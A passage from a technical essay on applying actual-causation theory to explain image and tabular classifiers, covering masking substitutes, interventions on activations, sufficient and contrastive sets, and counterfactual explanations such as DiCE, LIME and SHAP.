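The first term is the average output when we force *xᵢ* to *α* and let the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the same quantity averaged over all the values that *xᵢ* could take. To avoid running the network on thousands of inputs for each *α*, they approximate it near the average input *μ*:

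E[*y* | do(*xᵢ* = *α*)] ≈ *f*(*μ*) + ½ Tr(*H* Σ)

Here *f* is the network's function, *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives at *μ*, and Σ describes how the inputs vary together. Tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. The intervention sets the *i*-th entry of *μ* to *α* and the *i*-th row and column of Σ to 0, since a forced input no longer varies. For a digit classifier with four hidden layers, a further shortcut reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

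They contrast this average with the individual causal effect, which is the change in output for one input when *xᵢ* becomes *α* and the rest stays the same. They think the individual effect can mislead because it depends on the other inputs. They make a similar criticism of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference point to the actual input. For the function *y* = *ab* and the reference point (2, 2), it gives *a* = 3 a score of about 3.5 when *b* is 5 and about 51 when *b* is 100. They call this misleading because *a* has the same value both times.

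The dependence on *b* is correct, however, for a question about actual causes. Lowering *a* from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in one case and by 100 in the other. The average effect of *a* = 3 is the same in both cases because it averages over *b*.

Suppose "winner" appears in a tenth of all messages. If we put "prize" in every message, the spam filter labels all of them as spam, and if we remove "prize" from every message, it still labels a tenth as spam. The average effect of the word is therefore 0.9, whether or not the message we are asking about also contains "winner". Like any averaged importance score, it measures only the word's effect across messages, not its role in the decision about a particular one.

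One of their experiments has the same limitation. They trained a recurrent network on sequences whose label depended only on the first three entries. The average effect of the third entry was zero, while integrated gradients gave it a positive score. Zero was correct, because replacing the third entry with noise changed none of a million predictions. Replacing the second entry with noise changed only nine, yet its average effect was positive. For almost every individual sequence, this test gives no reason to call the second entry a cause of the label.

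*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to inputs that influence one another. It splits an input's average effect into direct and indirect parts. For the direct part, we change the input and hold the inputs it influences at their baseline values. For the indirect part, we hold the input at its baseline value and change the inputs it influences. Holding variables fixed resembles a contingency, but the modified definition holds them at their actual values.

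### Choosing the variable, the contingency and the outcome

A single pixel rarely decides a label, so most methods change whole regions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a preset masking value replaces it. The output variable is 1 if the network still gives the original label. This model allows only one alternative for each pixel, compared with 255 in the but-for test for a pixel with 256 levels of brightness.

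One can also intervene on a property of the scene, such as whether a face has a beard. Parafita and Vitrià propose generating several altered versions of the same face and averaging the classifier's predictions over them. This average still concerns a single case, but it depends on an image generator that can add a beard without changing anything else. Parafita and Vitrià found that existing generators did not meet this requirement.

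Inside the network, the variable may be a neuron or a single connection. Silencing a neuron cuts all its outgoing connections at once. Changing a weight goes further because it alters an equation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so changing one alters the equation at all of them.

The experimenter also chooses what to hold fixed. Covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged, so holding them at their actual values makes no difference. Chockler and colleagues argue that this independence is a fact about images and not just a convenient assumption, since a person who steps in front of a bus does not alter the visible parts of the bus. Contingencies matter for hidden neurons, because a change to one neuron spreads through the later layers unless the experimenter freezes some of them.

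Finally, the analyst must define what counts as the same output. Chockler and colleagues require only the same top label, while Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, also run tests that require the network to keep a set share of its original confidence, up to 90 percent. Suppose that covering a cat's ear lowers the score for "cat" from 0.95 to 0.6, but "cat" remains the top label. The ear is then a but-for cause of the score being above 0.9, but not of the label.

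### What to put in place of the original

Black is the simplest substitute for part of an image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that many studies of satellite images use a constant value, often zero. But a black rectangle may look like a shadow or a dark object. The average colour of the data stands out less, though it still leaves a flat patch with sharp edges. Blurring avoids the edges but preserves colours and rough shapes, from which the network may still recognise the object. Pixels sampled from other images have realistic values but may add content from those images.

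The colour of a patch can also affect different networks differently, so a grey mask is not a neutral choice for every network. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) reports that classical convolutional networks did worst when the covering patch had a neutral colour. Most transformers, a newer architecture, did worse with colours related to the scene, as people did.

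A generative model can instead fill the gap with whatever is likely given the rest of the picture. The result looks natural, but the test then shows whether the label depends on anything in the region that the rest of the picture does not already imply. If we remove a wheel from a picture of a car, the generator will probably paint another wheel, so the label stays the same and the wheel does not count as a cause.

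An activation is usually replaced with zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Zero is a normal value for a neuron that is often inactive, but other neurons may never produce it. The average removes what is specific to the current input. A value from another input is one the neuron actually produces, and it allows a more precise question, such as what would have happened if this neuron had responded as it does to an image of a dog.

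### A blind spot of every fixed substitute

A pixel that already equals the masking value in the original image can never be a cause. Masking it gives the same image as leaving it alone, whatever we do to the other pixels, so the network gives the same output.

It follows that *i* cannot satisfy AC2 by itself. If a larger set that includes *i* satisfies AC2, the set without *i* also satisfies it with the same variables held fixed. AC3 then rules out the larger set, so no cause can contain *i*. By the same reasoning, *i* cannot belong to a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the label.

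The proof makes no assumption about the network. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, masking with black can never identify purely black fur as a cause, even if a grey patch over the cat would change the label. Similarly, zeroing activations can never identify an inactive neuron as a cause. If a neuron responds to dogs and lowers the score for "cat", its inactivity may be one reason why the network labels a picture as a cat, but setting it to zero changes nothing because it is already zero.

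Allowing several substitute values removes this blind spot, since AC2 requires only one alternative that changes the outcome. But more pixels then pass the test, some of them because of a single odd value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid choosing one value by averaging over the whole range, but an input then scores zero whenever its actual value produces the average output.

### How much the substitute matters

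In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of substitute for a pixel's value affects tests of attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the network's output for the label falls. They compared over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The substitutes included noise, single values, local averages and versions that kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the substitute, both for ResNet-50 and for a transformer.

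Two interventions can rank the same features differently even in a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Setting *xᵢ* to zero lowers the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, while adding noise *ξ* to it raises the output by *wᵢξ*, whatever *xᵢ* was. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Zeroing them lowers the output by 10 and 3 respectively, so the first looks more important. Adding noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second looks more important. A linear model has no interactions between features, so the rankings differ only because the interventions compare the input with different alternatives.

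The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. They measured how unusual each image was by its distance from the nearest normal image in the network's internal representation. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas 80 percent of the deletion score came from images still close to normal.

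Causal tests differ in how far they take an image from normal ones, which matters when choosing between them. A but-for test that covers a few pixels usually produces an image close to normal ones. A search for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the label covers almost the whole image, since the sets that Chockler and colleagues find average 3 to 5 percent of it. Picard and colleagues found that the network confidently assigned a label to most images made up entirely of the substitute value. If that label is the original image's label, the smallest sufficient set in the model of Chockler and colleagues is empty.

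Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing substitutes they tested both removed information well and kept images close to normal, and generated fill did not solve the problem. They propose optimising a substitute image for each network so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, and they report that this balances the two aims better.

Chanchal and colleagues show that the substitute value also changes which pixels a causal method picks out. They searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in 150 images from each of three datasets, using three convolutional networks and four masking values: the minimum, the maximum, the average and zero. They pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network kept the label. No masking value was consistently best. For one network, the minimum and the maximum gave similar results on two datasets,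 while zero seemed most suitable on the third. In one picture of an ibex, the network labelled each set found with the masking values "ibex", though none of the sets overlapped the animal.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) reports results for networks that learn to output a small set of sufficient pixels along with each label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the results depended strongly on what replaced the remaining pixels.

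| What replaced the other pixels | Average size of the set | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 50.8% of the image | 89.77% |
| random values from the full range | 50.75% | 15.95% |
| random values close to the original | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| the most damaging values found close to the original | 12.99% | 90.43% |

Sets of about a tenth of the image were enough when the other pixels could change only slightly, but the sets covered half the image when the other pixels were set to zero. The networks were trained with different forms of masking, so these figures reflect differences in training as well as in measurement.

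The choice of replacement value can also favour a method in its own evaluation. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) replaces regions with noise computed separately for each image, to keep the altered image close to normal. It reports better insertion and deletion scores than black-box occlusion, but those tests use the same kind of noise as the method. The results from linear models suggest this could give the method an advantage.

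### States the network never meets

Training on ordinary photographs does not prepare a network to classify an image partly covered by a grey rectangle. If covering a region changes the label, the original label may have depended on that region, or the label may have changed because the masked image is unlike the training photographs. Many critics of masking raise this objection.

The causal claim is still true of the intervention someone ran, because the network's equations cover every possible input. The objection is about whether that alternative is relevant, which is close to Halpern's question of whether a witness is normal enough. One could rank normality by distance from normal inputs and reject witnesses that are too far away. But rejecting every unnatural state would be too strict, since it would also rule out the witness for Suzy's throw. Freezing a neuron while its inputs change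 can likewise create a state that the network never reaches on its own.

Chockler and colleagues reply that a partly covered photograph is a valid image, since objects often block one another in real life. This argument is convincing for a patch over part of a bus, but less so when 95 percent of the photograph is covered.

Chanchal and colleagues try to avoid substitute pixels. Their method, ConvAD, tracks which activations in a convolutional network come from the masked region and sets them to zero as the image passes through. With nothing masked, the altered network provably gives the same output as the original. They report 30 to 40 percent better average robustness than other methods on the background test. However, zero is still a substitute value, only deeper in the network. Some activations also combine masked and unmasked pixels, and the method cannot separate the two.

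Interventions on activations can also produce unnatural states, even when every substituted value comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, and one input produces (*r*, 0) while another produces (0, *r*). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the origin and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this.

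Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three common types of intervention. One shifts activations by the average difference between two conditions, another replaces them with a simplified reconstruction, and the third swaps learned directions between inputs. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid. A deviation is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on the later layers.

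They construct a small circuit to show when it is harmful. The circuit receives four numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) and has three hidden units, which compute 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5, *b* − 0.5, and *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*. Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative, and the circuit predicts class A if the sum of the outputs is positive. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each state of class B. The last row of the table shows the average of the two natural states of class A.

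| State | Four inputs | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| class B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| class B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| average of class A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

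Both shifted states are classified as A, but the first is classified that way through the third hidden unit, which is inactive for every natural state. The classifications alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the intervention isolates what distinguishes the classes. In an extended version of the circuit, the same shift leaves the result at class A in some contexts but changes it to a third class in others, so a test in only one context could miss the problem.

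Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the shifted states to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, and they take this to confirm that the effect was artificial. The last row makes this less convincing, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A states, and the circuit does not assign even that average to class A. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, which is also a reason to be careful about using averages as substitute activations.

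As a remedy, they propose adding a penalty when learning which directions to swap, which pulls each altered state towards an average of natural states with the intended properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the deviation without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, the penalty reduced the deviation from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 percent with or without it. Alignments with smaller deviations also worked better on new classes. They acknowledge that a hidden pathway could still be active when the deviation is smaller, and they have no general method for telling harmful deviations from harmless ones.

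*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score language models' answers, automatically flags a substituted activation if its distance from the average, adjusted for how activations normally vary, is more than 2. It then labels the deviation harmful if the intervention's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. Its documentation cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a sizeable share of large effects is spurious, but they showed that deviations are common and built the harmful cases by hand. A large effect may also be genuine, and an intervention with a small effect may still cause a change that appears only in another context. The distance threshold is doubtful too, because the typical adjusted distance for normally distributed activations with 100 dimensions is about 10. Unless the library rescales this distance, the check would flag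 almost every natural activation.

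## From causes to explanations of a classifier's output

The spam message in the first example contained "prize", "winner" and a link. Under the modified definition, the two words together caused the label, so the sender could have prevented it by deleting them. Someone who asks why the filter caught the message may prefer the shorter answer that it contains "prize" and the filter labels every message with that word as spam. Chockler and Halpern use a definition of explanation, from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, that combines the idea of what would have prevented the label with the idea of what guarantees it.

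### Sufficient causes

With the same notation as before, *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of *φ* in (*M*, *u*) if four conditions hold:

- SC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *φ*.
- SC2: at least one event in *X* = *x* is part of an actual cause of *φ* in (*M*, *u*).
- SC3: (*M*, *u*′) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*]*φ* for every context *u*′.
- SC4: no strict subset of *X* satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

SC2 connects the event to what actually happened, and SC3 requires that setting *X* to *x* produce the outcome in every context the model allows, not just the actual one.

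Chockler and Halpern illustrate the conditions with three arsonists and a dry forest. The context determines who drops a match and how many matches a fire needs. The first three rows of the table are theirs.

| Context | Matches needed | Arsonists who drop one | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 1 | 1 and 2 | yes |
| *u*₂ | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| *u*₃ | 2 | 1 and 3 | yes |
| *u*₄ | 2 | none | no |

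They claim that matches 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause of the fire in *u*₁ and *u*₂. This is not quite right with only their three contexts, because the forest burns in all three. Match 1 alone therefore satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3 in *u*₁, so the pair fails SC4. Adding *u*₄ fixes the example, because two matches are needed to start a fire there.

In *u*₃ the pair fails SC1, since arsonist 2 drops nothing. In *u*₁ the pair is an actual cause, so SC2 holds. In *u*₂ the actual cause is all three matches, and no smaller set is a cause. SC2 still holds there because it requires only that match 1 or match 2 belong to some cause, and both belong to this one. Without SC2, irrelevant facts could qualify whenever the outcome occurs in every context. If the model contained only the first three rows, the fact that arsonist 1 wore a hat would satisfy SC1 and SC3.

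### Explanations for a given audience

A person who wants an explanation usually regards only some contexts as possible. Halpern's definition therefore includes a set *K* of contexts. *X* = *x* is an explanation of *φ* relative to *K* if:

- EX1: in every context in *K* where *X* = *x* and *φ* both hold, some event in *X* = *x* is part of an actual cause of *φ*; and in every context in *K*, setting *X* to *x* produces *φ*.
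- EX2: no strict subset of *X* satisfies EX1.
- EX3: *X* = *x* and *φ* both hold in at least one context in *K*.

The two halves of EX1 are SC2 and SC3, restricted to *K*. Any two matches explain the fire to someone who considers all four contexts possible, but any single match is enough for someone who knows that the forest burned and so considers only *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ possible. EX3 excludes explanations that the listener already knows to be false. For example, if *K* contained only *u*₁ and *u*₄, matches 1 and 3 together would satisfy EX1 and EX2, even though arsonist 3 drops nothing in either context.

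Real classifiers rarely meet these strict conditions in full. A partial explanation has a goodness (*α*, *β*), a pair of lower bounds on probabilities. *α* concerns necessity and bounds the probability that some event in *X* = *x* is part of an actual cause of *φ*, among the contexts in *K* where *X* = *x* and *φ* both hold. *β* concerns sufficiency and bounds the probability that setting *X* to *x* produces *φ* in the contexts in *K*.

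### When inputs do not affect one another

To apply these definitions to a classifier, Chockler and Halpern use a model with one variable for each input and one for the output. No input affects another, and every combination of input values occurs in some context, so each context is a possible image. They concede that this independence does not generally hold in photographs, where a cat's ear usually has an eye below it, but they assume it because it greatly simplifies the analysis.

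When a classifier's inputs are independent, contingencies are irrelevant, as in the spam filter. A contingency cannot include the output, because holding the output fixed would preserve the label, and the other inputs keep their actual values anyway. AC2 then requires only that some change to *X* alone would change the output, and AC3 requires that no proper subset of *X* would suffice. A set that meets these conditions is called a contrastive set, so the actual causes of a label are exactly its contrastive sets. An experimenter could therefore find every cause the theory identifies by changing the inputs in every combination and observing the output.

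This uses AC3 as stated earlier, under which a set of inputs is not a cause if a smaller set within it is enough for some choice of replacement values. Chockler and Halpern print a weaker version, which tests the smaller set only with the replacement values used for the larger one. The two versions agree when each input has two possible values, but can differ when inputs have more. Suppose a label changes if we set one pixel to white, or if we set both that pixel and its neighbour to grey. The two pixels are a cause under the printed version, because neither grey value is enough alone, but not under the version used here, because setting the first pixel to white is enough.

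Chockler and Halpern also prove that SC2 is redundant under four assumptions: the inputs are independent, every combination of their values occurs in some context, the output depends directly only on the inputs, and some combination would change the output. Any set of inputs that satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4 is then a sufficient cause (Theorem 1).

To prove SC2, let *Y* be the set of inputs altered by a smallest possible change that changes the output. If *Y* contained nothing from *X*, then *X* would keep its actual values, and by SC3 the output would stay the same. So *Y* and *X* share at least one input. Since *Y* is a contrastive set, it is an actual cause, and the shared input is part of that cause, as SC2 requires. In a classifier of this kind, a sufficient cause is a sufficient set, meaning a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output when kept at its actual values.

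The theorem fails without independence. Suppose a main switch *B* turns on a relay *A*, and either one lights a lamp *C*, so that *A* = *B* and *C* = max(*A*, *B*). When all three are on, *A* = 1 satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4, because setting *A* to 1 guarantees that the lamp is lit. But *B* = 1 is a cause by itself, because turning off the main switch also turns off the relay. Turning off the relay alone leaves the lamp lit, so *A* = 1 is not part of any cause and SC2 fails.

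Chockler and Halpern add that, under the same assumptions, one can skip the first half of EX1. This is safe only if *K* contains every context. For example, a different spam filter might label a message as spam if it contains "prize", or if it contains both "winner" and a link. Let *K* consist of two messages, one with "prize" and a link, the other with "winner" alone. Adding a link to the second message makes it spam, so a link guarantees the label throughout *K*. Yet the link is not part of any cause of the first message's label, because that label depends only on "prize". The first half of EX1 prevents the link from counting as an explanation.

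### How sufficient and contrastive sets determine each other

Researchers in logic-based explanation reached the same two kinds of set without a theory of actual causation. They call a sufficient set an abductive explanation and a contrastive set a contrastive explanation. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that either collection of sets determines the other. Each sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one input with every contrastive set, and vice versa.

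The running example is a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text from four two-valued inputs: the text's length, whether it starts a new thread, whether the user knows the author, and where the user is. It predicts "reads" if the text is short and either the thread is new or the user knows the author, and "skips" otherwise. In one case the text is short, the thread is new, and the user knows the author and is at work.

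| What we change | Prediction |
|---|---|
| nothing | reads |
| length to long | skips |
| thread to follow-up | reads |
| author to unknown | reads |
| thread to follow-up and author to unknown | skips |
| place to home | reads |

The contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}. A set that shares an input with each of these must contain length and either thread or author, so the sufficient sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. Conversely, a set that shares an input with each sufficient set must contain either length or both thread and author. This gives back the contrastive sets, and the place is in none of the four sets.

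After inspecting the decision tree, Ignatiev and colleagues name {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation in this case. They missed {length, author}, which follows from the duality. If the text is short and the author is known, the prediction is "reads" whether or not the thread is new.

The general argument is similar. A set of inputs guarantees the output if and only if changing only the other inputs can't alter it, which means that every change that alters the output includes at least one input in the set. Keeping only the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal contrastive sets gives the duality. Ignatiev and colleagues derived it in 2020 from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. The facts about the inputs contradict the false claim that the classifier gave a different output. A sufficient set is a minimal collection of these facts that still contradicts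 the claim, and a contrastive set is a minimal collection that we have to drop to remove the contradiction.

It follows that an input belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The two approaches therefore give the same answer about which inputs matter at all, and differ only in how they group those inputs.

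The numbers of contrastive and sufficient sets can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier needs at least one active input from each of ten pairs, and all twenty inputs are active. There are ten contrastive sets, one for each pair, but 1,024 sufficient sets, since there are two choices in each pair. This difference can help with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to find contrastive examples and compute a smallest set containing at least one input from each than to search for a smallest sufficient set directly. Computing that set from the contrastive examples is NP-hard, though modern solvers can often do it in practice.

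### Counterfactual examples compared with minimal sets

Many tools explain a decision by producing a counterfactual example, a nearby input with a different label. The method of Wachter and others, from 2017, searches for an input *c* that minimises

loss(*f*(*c*), *y*) + *λ* dist(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the desired output, and *λ* sets the weight given to distance. A later tool, DiCE, generates several examples at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. The inputs that a successful example changes always include a contrastive set, but they may also include inputs that did not need to change.

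*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) measured this surplus. Its method starts with every input free to change, then fixes inputs one by one at their actual values, as long as some setting of the remaining free inputs still alters the output. A solver checks this condition exactly at each step. The paper compared the resulting sets with those from three tools on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The third tool, Growing Spheres, searches at increasing distances from the original input. The table shows the average number of inputs each tool changed, next to the size of the minimal sets for the same cases.

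| Tool | Tree ensembles: tool | Tree ensembles: minimal set | Neural networks: tool | Neural networks: minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.31 | 1.97 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 1.97 | 9.84 | 1.88 |
| Wachter and others | 20.59 | 1.97 | 20.12 | 1.98 |

The sets of inputs that DiCE changes are close in size to the minimal sets, and for a fifth of the neural network predictions they were smaller. They can be smaller because a minimal set is one with no part that is enough by itself, and a different set may still have fewer inputs. An example from the method of Wachter and others typically changes about ten times as many inputs as necessary, so a user who takes all those changes to be causes will mostly be wrong.

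In the same study, sufficient sets for the neural networks contained an average of 19.7 inputs, out of an average of 27 in the datasets. A list of 20 inputs that together guarantee a decision is correct but hard to use. The contrastive sets usually contained one or two inputs.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also add a guarantee to contrastive sets. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and it rejects an applicant who has only a job. Savings would change the decision as long as she keeps the job, while a guarantor would change it regardless of her job or savings. Plain contrastive sets list savings and a guarantor without showing this difference. Their version also lists the inputs that have to stay as they are for the change to work, about 21 on average for the neural networks.

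### Testing importance scores for necessity and sufficiency

Other tools score each input feature. LIME alters the input at random many times and fits a linear formula to the classifier's responses. SHAP averages a feature's contribution to the output across combinations of the other features. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used actual causation to compare such scores with counterfactual examples. In their view, scores mainly reflect sufficiency, while counterfactual examples reflect necessity.

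One of their examples is a classifier that outputs 1 if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, where both inputs range from 0 to 1 and both are actually 1. LIME and SHAP give *x*₁ much more importance because its weight is larger. But lowering either *x*₁ to 0.88 or *x*₂ to 0.49 is enough to change the output. Each input is therefore a but-for cause, and the only sufficient set contains both, so neither criterion ranks one input above the other.

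They then tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. To test necessity, they let DiCE or the method of Wachter and others change only one top-ranked feature, and counted how many of the requested counterfactual examples the method found. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others vary, and measured how far the success rate fell.

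In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50 percent, and it was often below 30. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual example. Sufficiency was near zero in both the German credit data and the income data. In a loan dataset, one feature dominated, a grade that the lender assigns. LIME ranked the grade first in 98 percent of cases and SHAP in 73 percent, and changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual example. But with DiCE, that feature's sufficiency stayed below 20 percent.

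In a hospital dataset with 222 features, LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactual examples as its first or second. The importance scores from LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in data on drilling prospects, where a feature that LIME or SHAP ranks higher is sometimes less necessary or less sufficient than one it ranks lower.

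These results are good evidence that a high score does not identify a cause, but parts of the test are strict. If sufficient sets are usually large, holding one feature fixed while 19 others vary will almost never preserve a decision. The necessity measure counts only distinct examples, so a feature with two possible values can supply at most one of the eight examples requested, however decisive it is. Comparing one feature with all those outside the top three also favours the larger group.

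### What Chockler and Halpern correct

Chockler and Halpern accept the general approach but find that Mothilal and Tan depart from Halpern's definition in three ways. They allow contingencies to set variables to values other than their actual ones, and they take *K* to be all possible inputs. They also require some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, whereas Halpern requires only that something in the explanation be part of a cause.

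An election shows why the last difference matters. Three people each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. By Halpern's definition, *A*'s vote explains the victory because it guarantees the result and, whenever *A* votes, is part of the cause, which consists of all the votes cast. But if someone else votes too, *A*'s vote is not a cause by itself. Chockler and Halpern conclude that under Mothilal and Tan's stricter requirement, only all three votes together can be an explanation. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. Each pair is a separate explanation under Halpern's definition, but only the two pairs together are an explanation under the stricter requirement.

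The objection applies to Mothilal and Tan's measurements, which used the but-for test, but not to the definition they printed. That definition lets contingencies take any values, so we may suppose that the other two voters abstained, which makes *A*'s vote an actual cause in every case. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, *A*'s vote has a necessity of 1 under Halpern's definition but a but-for necessity of only one quarter, because it is decisive only when both others abstain.

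Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 2 shows that if changing *X* alone would alter the output, some subset of *X* is an actual cause. Any explanation that reaches a given *α* on the stricter but-for measure therefore also reaches it on Halpern's. Chockler and Halpern say that the experimental results therefore carry over essentially unchanged. This claim is too strong, because the main results were low scores, and the theorem allows those scores to be higher on Halpern's measure. For example, a feature with a but-for necessity of 30 percent could be part of a cause in every case.

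In one of their examples, if *K* contains only photographs in which the whole cat is visible, painting over the head might never change the label, because the body is enough to produce it. The head's but-for necessity is then zero, even though the head and body together may be a cause.

Partial explanations also lose the benefit of Theorem 1, since *α* and *β* can hold in different contexts. Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier that gives a certain label if an even number of the last 2*n* pixels are dark, but if none of them are dark, it gives the label only if the first pixel is dark. The number is even often enough that a dark first pixel goes with this label 90 percent of the time. Yet the first pixel is part of a cause only when none of the other pixels are dark, which happens in one in 2²ⁿ⁻¹ of the relevant cases. High sufficiency alone is therefore weak evidence of causation,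 even with independent inputs.

### Explaining "no tumour"

A classifier may output that something is absent, such as "no tumour" for a brain scan, in which case the image contains no object to point to. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition still applies. A set of pixels explains "no tumour" if setting them to their actual values makes that output very likely in other scans too, and if at least one of them belongs to a minimal set of pixels whose change would produce "tumour".

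Suppose a classifier reports a tumour if it finds a bright block of 3 by 3 pixels, and it is given a scan of 12 by 12 pixels, all dark. The block has 100 possible positions, and the nine pixels at each position form a contrastive set, because brightening them would change the output. By the duality, a sufficient set has to include at least one pixel from each of these sets. Every third pixel in every third row is enough, which makes sixteen pixels. As long as they stay dark, the scan can't contain a bright 3 by 3 block.

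Chockler and Halpern propose the same kind of net for real scans, with gaps smaller than the smallest tumour the classifier recognises. It works because tumours appear light on these scans, so a dark patch rules out a tumour there. They note that such a net would not explain why a picture contains no cat, since cats have many colours.

These measures also work badly for rare events. If one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, the classifier outputs "no tumour" for 99.9 percent of scans. Setting a single pixel to an ordinary value hardly changes that, so the pixel's *β* is about 0.999. Its *α* can be high too, because the pixel may belong to a group whose change would make a tumour appear in the image. A single ordinary pixel can therefore count as an excellent explanation of the output "no tumour".

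In response, Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and require *α* and *β* to be very close to 1. If 30 percent of those scans show a tumour, the single pixel's *β* falls to about 0.7, and an explanation has to cover all the likely sites. Accepting a smaller *β* would give a shorter explanation that covers only the most suspicious regions, much as a radiologist might point to a doubtful spot and say why it is harmless. Restricting *K* to scans in which all other regions are blank would also give this shorter explanation.

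This solves the technical problem but leaves the analyst a lot of freedom, because the same pixels can be an excellent or a poor explanation of the same output, depending on which patients the probabilities come from. The method was also only a proposal. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that no existing tool for image classifiers could explain absence. These tools build an explanation from a ranking of pixels, and there is no obvious ranking to start from when a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain.

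### What a rejected applicant learns

In a 2022 review, Chou and colleagues objected that counterfactual examples do not clearly provide causal understanding. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) tests this objection using the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation. Under this definition, an input is a direct cause if some intervention on it changes the output while the other variables stay fixed. Baron also allows several inputs to count as one variable, so they can be a cause together.

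He concludes that a counterfactual example always gives some true causal information, because the inputs it changes are together enough to alter the output, but not necessarily all of it. In one of his cases, a bank rejects Sara's loan application and tells her that she would have succeeded if she had $4,000 more income, had $4,000 more savings, or were six years younger. The list includes only the smallest changes that work, so it leaves out larger changes to something else, such as her debt, that might also have worked.

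The omission could be deliberate, as in Baron's example of Alex, who suspects that a bank rejected him because of his race. The bank can choose a distance measure under which any change of race is large, so the search always finds a nearer example that changes something else. Everything the bank tells Alex is true, but he still cannot tell whether he has grounds to contest the decision.

The positive half of the verdict is weaker than it sounds, because Baron's groups need not be minimal. If an example removes "prize", "winner" and the link from the spam message, his test counts all three together as a cause, with the link as part of it. AC3 excludes the link because removing the two words is enough to change the classification. Some tools change many inputs unnecessarily, so this condition makes a real difference to what users would believe.

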